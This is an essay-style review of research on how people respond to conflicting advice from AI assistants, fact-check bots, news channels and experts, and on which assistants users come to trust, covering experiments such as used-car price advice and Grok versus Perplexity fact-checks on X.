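The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers sorted cases by agreement afterwards instead of controlling when the advisers agreed. The unanimous cases were therefore also easier, so the effect of agreement is confounded with the effect of an easy question. To separate the two, researchers would have to make agreement unrelated to accuracy and see whether people still followed it.

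### Used cars and agreement that means nothing

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in online used-car listings were reasonable or too high. Participants could see photographs and technical details of each car, and advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the right answers beforehand.

The researchers had called the model three times for each listing. One call used the price and the photographs, another used the price and the specifications, and a third used everything and produced the overall advice. Half the participants saw only the overall advice. The other half also saw the verdicts based on photographs and on specifications, which sometimes conflicted. Some people in each half also read explanations.

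The important step was the choice of listings. Mishra and colleagues selected them so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time when the two partial verdicts agreed and also 75% of the time when they conflicted. Agreement therefore gave participants no information about whether to trust the advice. They had expected that seeing a conflict would help people catch errors, and had registered that prediction before the experiment. This is what they found:

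| | Partial verdicts hidden | Partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflicted: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflicted: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, while visible disagreement had almost no effect. The difference between the two effects is much too large to be chance, although the figures for wrong advice depend on only eight listings of each kind.

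Showing agreement still improved accuracy on those listings by 3.8 percentage points because the advice was usually right. People followed right advice 9.2 points more often and wrong advice 12.5 points more often when they saw the agreement. If they reacted the same way to a model that was right less than about 58% of the time, showing agreement would lower their accuracy.

Most participants would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI's overall advice. That advice was right 75% of the time, while participants averaged 62% to 67%, depending on what they saw. They rejected the advice on 30.5% of listings, and it was right on about two-thirds of those. Explanations made participants slightly more accurate, mostly because they followed correct advice more often. There was no sign that they got better at spotting wrong advice.

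People rejected wrong advice somewhat more often on listings where the AI answers conflicted, even when they couldn't see the conflict. Something about the cars may have made them suspicious. The evidence for this is weak, but if it's right, people picked up useful clues from the listings and learned nothing more from seeing the conflict.

### Why agreement persuades more than disagreement warns

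The car experiment shows this asymmetry most clearly, because agreement had an effect there even though it had no value as evidence. The next table sets it beside the other experiments that allow a similar comparison. Each cell shows how often people followed the AI when they saw a single answer, then how often they did when they saw agreement or disagreement.

| Study | Effect of agreement | Effect of disagreement |
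|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 69% to 79% | 65% to 65% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, income | 54% to 84% | 54% to 44% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, reoffending | 33% to 56% | 33% to 28% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, dating | 43% to 63% | 43% to 35% |
| Lee and colleagues | 93% to 95% | 93% to 70% |
| Lu and colleagues, AI right | 87% to 83% | 87% to 67% |
| Lu and colleagues, AI wrong | 79% to 71% | 79% to 55% |

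The rows measure slightly different things. The panel and Nobel-question rows count people who switched from a conflicting first answer, and the panel figures are for three advisers. The car and film-review rows count every final answer that matched the AI. The film-review figures are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the researchers' regression for second advisers who usually agreed with the model.

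Agreement influenced people much more than disagreement did in the two 2026 experiments, but disagreement had more influence in the two 2024 experiments. Several explanations are possible, and no experiment has tested them against each other.

One possible reason is how much people trusted a single answer. On the film reviews and the Nobel question, they followed it about 80% to 90% of the time, so agreement could raise that rate only a little, while disagreement could lower it a lot. On the panel tasks, people often ignored a lone adviser, so agreement could raise the rate more. If this is the main reason, disagreement would most affect users who normally take an assistant at its word, and agreement would most affect sceptical users.

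The experiments also differ in whether the conflict looked settled. The second opinion on a film review came from a separate adviser, and nobody had reconciled it with the first. With the car listings, participants also saw an overall verdict based on both the photographs and the specifications, so they could reasonably have assumed that the model had already dealt with the conflict. Perplexity's Model Council resembles the car display in this respect because it gives a single combined answer. Someone comparing answers from two apps is closer to the person reading two opinions on a film review.

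Mishra and colleagues suggest further reasons why people ignored the conflict. Nothing on the screen indicated what a conflict meant for the reliability of the advice. Each explanation covered only its own evidence, so none of them explained why the photographs and the specifications supported different verdicts. The verdicts based on photographs also tended to be that the price was reasonable, which may have made a conflict seem unimportant. The researchers did not record whether participants looked at the partial verdicts, though people must have noticed them on the listings where agreement had an effect.

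Sensible counting would also produce some asymmetry. If advisers are independent, a third vote on the same side greatly raises the odds that it is right, while a 2–1 split leaves the odds where a single adviser would. People in the panel experiment behaved roughly like this. Participants judging cars may have been applying the same rule, since nobody told them that agreement meant nothing and they got no feedback that would have shown it. The rule is reasonable when sources are independent, but it becomes a problem with three calls to one model, or with rival models as closely correlated as the leading ones Hossain and colleagues tested.

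A more consistent finding is that, where researchers could separate right advice from wrong, seeing agreement or disagreement generally shifted people's acceptance of both in the same direction. People became more sceptical of both right and wrong verdicts in Lu and colleagues' study, and more accepting of both in Mishra and colleagues' study. Whether accuracy improved then depended mostly on how reliable the advice was. The results for the 31 people who requested second opinions and for the three self-contradictory explanations may be exceptions, but neither is strong evidence.

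This counts against the simplest version of the view that seeing disagreement makes people wiser. The claim that disagreement confuses people fits the results from the 3–2 panels but not the 4–1 panels, where accuracy improved despite the dissent. The concern about independence has the clearest support, because people treated two verdicts from one model as if each confirmed the other.

### From these tasks to rival assistants

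None of these experiments used conflicting answers from competing products. The film-review judgments attributed to another AI were human opinions, the panels consisted of decision trees, and the Nobel passages, the light-bulb answers and the car verdicts each came from a single model. Real assistants differ in reputation, tone and sources, and people may already prefer one of them. Someone who trusts Claude and distrusts Grok might ignore a contradiction that would worry them if both answers came from unfamiliar assistants.

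The tasks are also very different from a public dispute. People's identities aren't tied to questions such as the price of a used car. Only the three studies of answers from a single model used factual questions, and those were obscure or tricky rather than politically charged. One person in the Nobel experiment noticed that one of the two conflicting passages matched their own first answer and took this as a sign that it could be correct. If people did the same on questions they care about, a split between assistants could give everyone an excuse to keep the belief they started with.

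Participants had little to gain from being right. Most of the experiments for which pay is known offered a fixed sum, such as £2.50 in the car experiment, and the bonus in the film-review experiment was only five cents per correct answer. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine would have much more reason to think about a contradiction, but someone checking a rumour before sharing it may well be in as much of a hurry as the crowd workers were.

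In the three experiments on judgement tasks, the advisers were right only 70% to 75% of the time, because researchers need enough wrong advice to study how people handle it. Current assistants are much more accurate on many factual questions. If people reacted to second opinions on a 90% accurate assistant's answers as they did in the film review task, they would avoid about 1.2 mistakes in every 100 questions and make about 5.5 new ones. A good rival would probably contradict a more accurate assistant less often, which would reduce both numbers. Even so, a general loss of trust does more harm as assistants improve.

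The most serious gap is that participants mostly had to choose between the answers they were shown. The rules of the Nobel experiment banned searching, and the film-review and panel tasks gave people nothing to look up. Yet a contradiction is valuable mainly because it might prompt someone to check. Kim and colleagues let people click on sources and found that providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, but they showed only one response at a time. These experiments therefore leave open whether someone who saw five conflicting verdicts on the Senate vote would look up what the Senate had done.

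## Which assistant users come to trust

The experiments on conflicting advice mostly lasted a few minutes and used advisers the participants had never met. People who use the same assistants for months can learn which ones to believe. Goldman thought an adviser's track record would be the novice's best evidence, but it helps only if the novice eventually finds out who was right. Users who never find out can still compare an assistant's answers with what they already believe, so people with different beliefs may come to trust different assistants.

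### Judging an assistant by whether it agrees

Suppose a woman is 70% sure that a claim is true. Assistant A says it is true and assistant B says it is false. She knows nothing about either assistant, so she thinks each is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or no better than a coin flip. She therefore expects each to be right 70% of the time.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives her new beliefs. The two answers cancel out, because she expects both assistants to be equally accurate, so she stays 70% sure of the claim. But her trust in the assistants changes. If she knew that an assistant had been right, the chance that it was reliable would rise from 50% to 64%. If she knew that it had been wrong, the chance would fall to 17%. Since she knows neither, she has to weight these figures by her own belief about the claim:

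Trust in A = 0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 17% = 50%

Trust in B = 0.3 × 64% + 0.7 × 17% = 31%

A man who starts out 30% sure of the claim does the reverse. He stays at 30%, keeps his trust in B at 50% and lowers his trust in A to 31%. If the same thing happens on five separate claims, they end up far apart:

| | Her trust in A | Her trust in B | His trust in A | His trust in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
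| After one disagreement | 50% | 31% | 31% | 50% |
| After five disagreements | 78% | 3% | 3% | 78% |
| After one disagreement, if both learn that A was right | 64% | 17% | 64% | 17% |

If the assistants then disagree about something neither person has an opinion on, she will be 80% sure that A is right, and he will be 80% sure that B is.

Neither user has reasoned badly. If her first impressions are right 70% of the time, an assistant that keeps contradicting them probably is unreliable. But he had the opposite impression of every claim, so his would then be right only 30% of the time. At least one of them has misplaced their trust, and the assistants' answers don't show which. With feedback, they would again agree about which assistant to trust, as the last row of the table shows.

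The disagreement also did some good. A's answer alone would have made her 84% sure of the claim. B's answer kept her from becoming more confident, even though it made her trust B less.

### How a small bias can grow

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show mathematically that even a slight political bias can greatly affect trust. In their model, a person faces a series of questions, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. For each question, they hear from one or more sources and also do their own reasoning, based on logic or experience. Nobody ever reveals the right answer. The person's reasoning may lean slightly towards the conservative or the liberal answer, but they are certain that it doesn't, so they judge the sources against it.

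A simplified version shows how the bias grows. Let *a* be the correlation between the person's own reasoning and the truth, and let α be the source's accuracy, defined as the correlation between its reports and the truth. If neither has a political bias and their errors are unrelated, the source's reports will have a correlation of *a* × α with the person's reasoning. Someone who knows *a* can therefore work out the source's accuracy by dividing the observed correlation by *a*.

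Now suppose the person's reasoning also has a correlation of *b* with the conservative position, and the source's reports have a correlation of β with it. If the conservative position is itself unrelated to the truth, as the model assumes, the observed correlation becomes *a*α + *b*β. The person still divides by *a*, and gets

estimated accuracy = α + (*b*/*a*)β

In one example, two people reason weakly on their own (*a* = 0.1) and have slight biases, one towards the conservative position (*b* = 0.05) and the other away from it (*b* = −0.05). Both follow an accurate neutral source and a less accurate one with a strong conservative bias (β = 0.7).

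| | Neutral source | Conservative source |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Estimate by the slightly conservative person | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Estimate by the slightly liberal person | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The conservative trusts the worse source more than the better one, and the liberal dismisses a somewhat useful source. If their own reasoning were better (*a* = 0.5), the same bias would give estimates of 0.57 and 0.43, and both would prefer the neutral source. The problem is therefore worst on subjects that people can't judge well for themselves, which are also where they most need help.

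In the full model, people are also unsure how good their own reasoning is, and can end up overconfident in it. Gentzkow and colleagues find that seeing all the sources instead of one can narrow the gap between opposing sides, leave it unchanged, or widen it. Consulting several assistants may therefore not be enough to teach users whom to trust, because they still have only their own reasoning to judge the assistants by.

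The model is a theory about news sources and politics, and it includes no data on how people use assistants. It also depends on the sources having different biases. Gentzkow and colleagues find that disagreement generally stays small when everyone follows the same unbiased source, even if they are biased themselves. Leading assistants share many of their errors, so the model may exaggerate how much their users would come to disagree. Its assumption that people never learn the truth is too strong for a Senate vote, but reasonable for many older controversies.

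### What feedback changes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people do learn the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and did no better than chance. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always for the wrong one. The fifth measured how much participants trusted the assistant by then.

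The third of their four experiments was the hardest test for the assistant. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose the question that each student was most confidently right about, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Students were 95% sure of their answers on average. Half the groups had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation. This is how often the roughly 200 students who talked to an assistant gave in:

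| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. An earlier experiment had no feedback and ended with a question the students were unsure about. The assistant that had always been right persuaded 90% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%.

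Feedback protected students from a bad assistant, but it also made a good assistant's mistake more persuasive. Of the students who had seen the assistant get four questions right, two-thirds let it talk them out of a correct answer. Users who rely on track records may therefore stop questioning an assistant that is usually right. A rival's contradiction could be useful then, but the study didn't test this because each student had only one assistant.

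People believed the assistants from the start and became more sceptical only when feedback revealed errors. In the fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, people followed an AI adviser 83% of the time and a human one 65% of the time. The AI was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but the difference was not significant for human advisers.

The no-feedback results don't show whether people come to trust an assistant that agrees with them. The researchers arranged for the assistant, helpful or not, to agree with each student in exactly half of the first four conversations, and for the student to have been right on half of those questions. Agreement therefore didn't indicate which kind of assistant a student had. Jones and colleagues cite Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), who found that people without feedback did learn which advisers were better, apparently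 by trusting those who confidently agreed with them. That method works when people's own answers are mostly right but fails when those answers are biased.

The feedback in these experiments was also immediate and certain, which is rare in public disputes. The researchers say that political and historical questions may never get a decisive answer.

### Whether people go looking for feedback

Users can get some feedback by checking an answer elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied when users do this. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search. The chatbot's answer was right for three questions and wrong for three. People could also use any other source, including other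 chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI website on every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult websites or other AI tools, but more likely to ask the same chatbot another question. If this holds outside the experiment, the users who overtrust chatbots the most are the least likely to find out that they do.

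But the researchers measured trust after the six questions, so checking the answers may also have affected trust. Someone who looked up six answers and found three wrong would have had good reason to report less trust.

Checking answers on a larger number of ordinary websites had no detectable effect on accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread. For example, when asked in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, the chatbot sometimes gave 2000, when Estonia passed a law on access. The researchers' answer was 2009, when France recognised it as a right. Someone who looked this up would have found support for both dates.

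People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as a way to verify answers. But when someone consulted more AI tools on a question than they usually did, they were no more likely to get it right, so people who use several tools may simply be better at this kind of task. The sample was also unusual, because most people dropped out when they learned that they had to install tracking software.

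### Grok and Perplexity on X

The largest study of rival assistants in everyday use, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), analysed all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to the Grok and Perplexity bots on X between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events. According to the news site Indicator, asking whether a post was true was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

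When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, they differed less sharply. The 13.6% figure is high for only two systems, since the five models in the Lenz test split between True and False on just 3% of claims. The bots ran on older models, and people may have asked them about the same post at different times or in different words. Posts that attract requests to both bots are probably more contentious than most.

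The researchers compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity did 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, but this was still significantly more often than either bot agreed with them. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its developer channel agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, so the public bot may perform worse than the underlying model can.

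A second comparison used Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the bots mostly agreed with the notes, but rated between 21% and 28% of the posts that the notes had called misleading as true. The notes are one of the few sources of outside feedback on the bots' answers. People proposed far fewer notes after Grok arrived, though Renault and colleagues do not claim that Grok caused the drop.

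People who asked Grok for fact-checks on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. X's overall mix of users can't explain this difference by itself, because both bots were on the platform.

Republican and Democratic users were both more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans than on posts by Democrats, and both bots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate. Republicans who preferred Grok were therefore not choosing a bot whose ratings consistently favored their party.

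Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' responses split by party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. This suggests that Grok's reputation affects how people receive its answers, regardless of their content.

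The study shows partisan differences in which bot people ask and in how they respond to Grok, but it doesn't show that disagreement between the bots caused either difference. To establish that, researchers would have to follow individual users and see whether they abandoned a bot after it contradicted them or a rival took their side.

### Does disagreement cause the sorting?

People can choose an assistant that matches their politics before it has told them anything. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…*, built two fact-checking bots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and was told to reflect liberal principles, while the other searched right-leaning sites and was told to reflect conservative ones. In one of their experiments, 293 Americans chose which bot to use after seeing only a list of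 its news sources, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot or Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot.

Nobody in this experiment had seen the bots disagree, so the choice must have come from what people already thought of the news sources, much as partisans choose their news. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative, and Republicans may likewise have preferred it from the start, without comparing its answers with those of other assistants.

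But once people used a bot, its politics had little effect on how much it changed their trust in headlines. In the other experiment, 412 people each rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, then checked four with the left bot and four with the right bot. Trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 points on average when a bot correctly confirmed it, and trust in a false one fell by 0.78 points when a bot correctly rejected it. The political distance between the person and the bot made a clear difference only for true headlines that were uncomfortable for the person's own side, where a bot seen as politically distant raised trust less than a more moderate one did.

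People also followed both bots when the bots were wrong. If a bot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as it rose when the bot correctly called a true headline true. Participants could read the bot's reasons and sources and ask it questions, but this didn't protect them from its mistakes.

These results may differ from the Grok experiment's because of the names. Grok is a well-known product with a controversial owner, while these bots were unfamiliar and usually cited independent fact-checkers such as Snopes. People might be willing to learn from an assistant with different politics if they judge its answer before its brand. But He and colleagues never had both bots check the same headline for the same person, so we don't know whether participants would have been as open-minded if they could have picked the answer they preferred.

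Partisan reactions to AI fact-checks also predate Grok. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large experiments in the US and UK during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. AI fact-checks generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both, and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation. Some of the difference between parties may therefore depend little on which assistant is answering.

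Tests of Grok's political leaning fit the idea that people chose it for its reputation better than the idea that they learned to trust it from its answers. If Republicans had learned to trust Grok because its answers agreed with them, one would expect those answers to lean right. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that when Americans rated the major models available by late summer 2025, they judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing. Results for a later version are mixed. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in a newer test, but still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. Both tests asked about politics and policy, and Grok may come across differently on disputed facts.

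Users may not want agreement as much as the worked example suggests. Research described by Stanford's business school found that people trusted neutrally worded answers more and were more willing to use the model that gave them. This preference could keep people with different politics on the same assistant. It could also reward false balance on settled questions, because people can recognize neutral wording but often can't tell whether an answer is right.

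Sorting does more harm when the assistants' answers differ more. In the study by He and colleagues, the left bot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines, depending on the experiment, and the right bot 80% to 86%. They were closer on false headlines, at 90% to 91% and 85% to 91%. Conservatives who chose the right bot therefore got slightly less accurate information, but mostly the same facts. Choosing between Grok and Perplexity on X mattered more, because on about one in seven posts that both had rated, one called the claim true and the other false.

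## How people respond to conflicting news, experts and fact-checkers

People had to deal with contradictory sources long before Grok and Perplexity existed. Researchers have studied how people combine several opinions, what they learn from a rival news channel and how they explain disagreements among scientists. Some of these studies lasted for weeks and dealt with live political disputes, which makes them more realistic than most AI experiments. But an AI assistant differs from a colleague, a television channel or a scientist, so some findings apply to it much better than others.

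### Several human advisers

Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, asked 170 students to estimate the years of 24 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw their own estimates next to those of two, four or eight other students chosen at random, and gave a final answer. They earned 25 cents for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. The table shows the students' average error in years, and what it would have been if they had followed a simple rule.

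| | Two advisers | Four advisers | Eight advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 70.4 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| Final estimate, after advice | 51.7 | 50.2 | 47.8 |
| Average of own estimate and all the advice | 46.9 | 42.8 | 40.7 |
| Middle value of own estimate and all the advice | 46.1 | 41.1 | 36.9 |

Advice cut the students' errors by 27% to 33%, but plain averaging would have cut them by 33% to 43%. Students with eight advisers were slightly less accurate than students with two would have been if they had averaged.

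The students did worse than the average because they favoured their own opinions. They kept their first estimate about 40% of the time, however many advisers they had, although fewer than 5% of first estimates were right. With four or eight advisers, the rule that best matched their final answers was to drop the one or two estimates furthest from their own and average the rest. They tended to drop these estimates even if other advisers supported them, and so lost some of the advice that could have corrected them. Dropping an estimate can be sensible when it is far from all the others, since such estimates are often blunders.

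In a second experiment, 75 people each saw two estimates that a computer had made up, one close to their own and the other three times as far away. Their final answers gave their own estimate a weight of 0.49, the near one 0.37 and the far one 0.16. People who knew less about the subject gave the far estimate more weight. Errors fell by 15% when both estimates lay in the direction of the truth and rose by 20% when both lay in the opposite direction. When the two estimates lay in different directions, accuracy hardly changed.

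In a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, Yaniv describes other experiments, on why people might be more confident in their less accurate judgments. Participants undervalued independent opinions that conflicted and overvalued agreement between correlated sources, which is the closest human parallel to rival models that share their errors. Yaniv and Milyavsky add that disagreement may lead people to ignore all their advisers and fall back on their own opinion, which resembles what happened when Tsuchiya and Baba's panels split three to two.

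The evidence is less clear on whether people should form an opinion before they ask. Yaniv (2012) argues that people who already have an estimate give too little weight to others' estimates, and that this reduces their accuracy more when they have several advisers. That would favour asking the assistants first. But Yaniv and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Sniezek and Buckley with two advisers and two-option questions, in which people who had answered for themselves first were the most accurate. On many contested facts, people already have an opinion before they open an app, so they can't choose to ask first.

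Averaging works less well for verdicts than for dates, where one student's early guess offsets another's late one. If True counts as 5 and False as 1, the average of the five verdicts on the Iran claim is 3, or Mixed, which none of the models chose. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the advisers share. The habit of discounting distant opinions probably does carry over to verdicts. Someone who is fairly sure that a rumour is true could easily take one assistant's "Mostly True" as confirmation and ignore another's "False".

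### A month of the other side's news

In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative television channel, to watch its rival CNN. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, describes the 763 participants as strongly conservative viewers who averaged 14 hours of Fox a week. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, Broockman and Kalla offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, while the other 459 kept their usual habits. The paid group took weekly quizzes to show they were watching, and averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks.

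Fortune (2022) and Washington Examiner's *All the news that partisans want to watch* report some of the differences between the two groups at the end:

| Statement or opinion | Change in the CNN group, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People suffer from long COVID | 5 more likely to believe it |
| Other countries handled COVID-19 better than the US | 6 more likely to believe it |
| Support for voting by mail | 7 more likely |
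| The president should focus on violent protesters more than on the coronavirus | 11 less likely to agree |
| Many more police will be shot if Joe Biden wins | 13 less likely to agree |

The first two rows come closest to contested facts, while the others are opinions or predictions. The participants' attitudes to race, climate change and policing hardly changed, and they remained firmly conservative.

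They also became more likely to say that Fox would not cover a mistake by Donald Trump. The contradiction made them view Fox, their existing source, less favourably, but they did not view CNN, the new one, more favourably. This is almost the reverse of what happens in Gentzkow and colleagues' model, where people lose trust in the source that contradicts them.

Broockman and Kalla explain the results by what each channel left out, which they call partisan coverage filtering. Fox had told its viewers almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the US than elsewhere, so CNN often gave them facts they hadn't heard, many of which they accepted. A second assistant could help in the same way by mentioning facts the first left out, such as that the Senate voted twice on the Iran resolution, but an opposite verdict with no reasons would give the user no new facts.

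Two months later, most participants had gone back to their old viewing habits, and their opinions had almost entirely reverted. A summary of the version published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, still describes substantial learning, but only on topics that CNN had covered.

### When opposing views harden opinions

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,652 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposite side. Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point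 policy opinion scale. Democrats who received it became more liberal by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance.

For Republicans who correctly answered every quiz question about the messages, the estimate was 0.60 points. Most of the increase comes from the method, so it isn't good evidence that the people who paid most attention reacted most strongly. The method assumes that the messages affected only people who complied, so a stricter definition of compliance spreads the same overall effect over fewer people. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans who got the offer answered everything correctly, and dividing the overall effect of 0.12 points by that share gives about 0.7, close to the reported figure. The safest estimate is therefore the overall effect.

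The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. CNN viewers saw hours of reporting, while Twitter users saw short messages from prominent partisans. Bail and colleagues suggest that dislike of elites may have made the reaction on Twitter worse. They also measured opinions about policy rather than beliefs about facts. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts their result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which news from opposing outlets reduced hostility between political camps.

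More exposure to the other side may also do very little. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment during the 2020 election in which researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The users saw more from the other side, but the change had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including belief in false claims.

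The evidence that contradicting people entrenches their false beliefs is therefore rather weak. Bail and colleagues themselves note that two studies had failed to reproduce earlier findings that factual corrections backfire. The CNN experiment is probably the better guide to how people respond when two assistants disagree about a fact, but its participants were paid to spend more than 20 hours with the second source. A user who glances at a second answer will probably learn much less, and may forget it sooner.

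### Checking a false story online

People who see two assistants disagree may search online to check. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested whether searching helps. In five experiments, Americans judged whether popular news articles were true, and the researchers encouraged or required some of them to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their verdicts served as the correct answers.

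Searching made people more likely to believe false stories. In the first experiment, it raised the chance that they rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, or about a fifth. In the second, people rated an article before and after searching. After the search, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false article changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed their answer to false. The overall effect was about as large for articles about COVID-19, and for articles that had been out for three to six months, which gave fact-checkers more time to respond.

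The fifth experiment looked for the reason by recording what people typed into Google and the results they got. Of those who searched about a false article, 38% got at least one result from an unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

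One false article claimed that COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates were leading to an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned at least one unreliable result, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so anyone who searched for it mostly found people who believed the story. Aslett and colleagues call this lack of reliable coverage a data void. People whose results came from more reliable sites were no more likely to believe the false stories than people who hadn't searched. This is only a correlation, and people who find better results may differ in other ways.

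Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. In a set of 100 articles, half of them false, people who searched would believe about 3.6 more true articles and 2.9 more false ones. In the second experiment, people judged the articles once before searching. Searching then raised belief in false articles by 7.1 points and in true ones by only 2.1, which could be chance. This experiment is closer to the situation of someone who already has an assistant's answer and searches for confirmation.

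These results seem to conflict with those of Luettgau and colleagues, who found that internet search helped people tell true political statements from false ones. The choice of topics probably explains much of the difference. Their statements were about immigration and climate change, which good sources had covered for years, whereas many of the false stories here came from low-quality sites and used terms that reliable outlets avoid.

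Assistants with web search can fall into the same data voids, as several apparently did with the story of the Chinese cargo planes. A user who pastes a rumour word for word into two assistants may get the same wrong answer from both because both found the same poor pages. If the assistants disagree and the user then searches for the rumour's headline, the results may persuade the user that the wrong assistant is right. Advice to "check it yourself" is therefore incomplete unless it includes searching in your own words and looking at who runs the sites you find.

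### When experts disagree

News reports can make experts look more divided than they are. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (University of Waterloo, 2016) explains that journalists usually give voice to both sides, even when only a few experts disagree with a large majority. This is the classic form of false balance, and telling people the true numbers may not prevent its effect. In one experiment, people who saw a balanced presentation perceived less agreement among experts. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where agreement was high. The presentation influenced them even though they seemed to have all the information they needed to correct for it.

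Comparing two assistants can produce the same illusion. Suppose nine in ten assistants would reject a rumour, but a user happens to ask one that rejects it and one that accepts it. The user sees an even split. Asking more assistants would make the split look less even, but the experiment suggests that two vivid, opposing answers could still influence the user more than the count.

Yaniv and Milyavsky cite research by Slovic which found that open debate among experts, for example about the health risks of foods and diets, lowers public trust in all of them. If users react to assistants the same way, a few well-publicised contradictions could make them doubt even answers that every assistant gets right.

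How people react may depend on why they think the experts disagree. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, surveyed 978 American adults in two studies. Each participant read about one real scientific dispute and rated possible causes of scientific disagreement from 1 (never a cause) to 5 (almost always a cause). The causes fell into three groups, with these average ratings:

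| Dispute | Methods and competence | Interests and values | Complexity and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level rise | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.48 |
| Marijuana | 3.46 | 3.28 | 3.22 |
| Dark matter | 3.43 | 3.09 | 3.45 |
| Dietary salt | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.28 |
| Nanotechnology | 3.39 | 3.32 | 3.40 |

Participants didn't settle on a single explanation. Their average rating for every cause was between "sometimes" and "often", and those who rated one kind of cause highly tended to rate the others highly too. They also didn't separate differences in method from differences in competence, although two competent scientists can measure the same thing in different ways.

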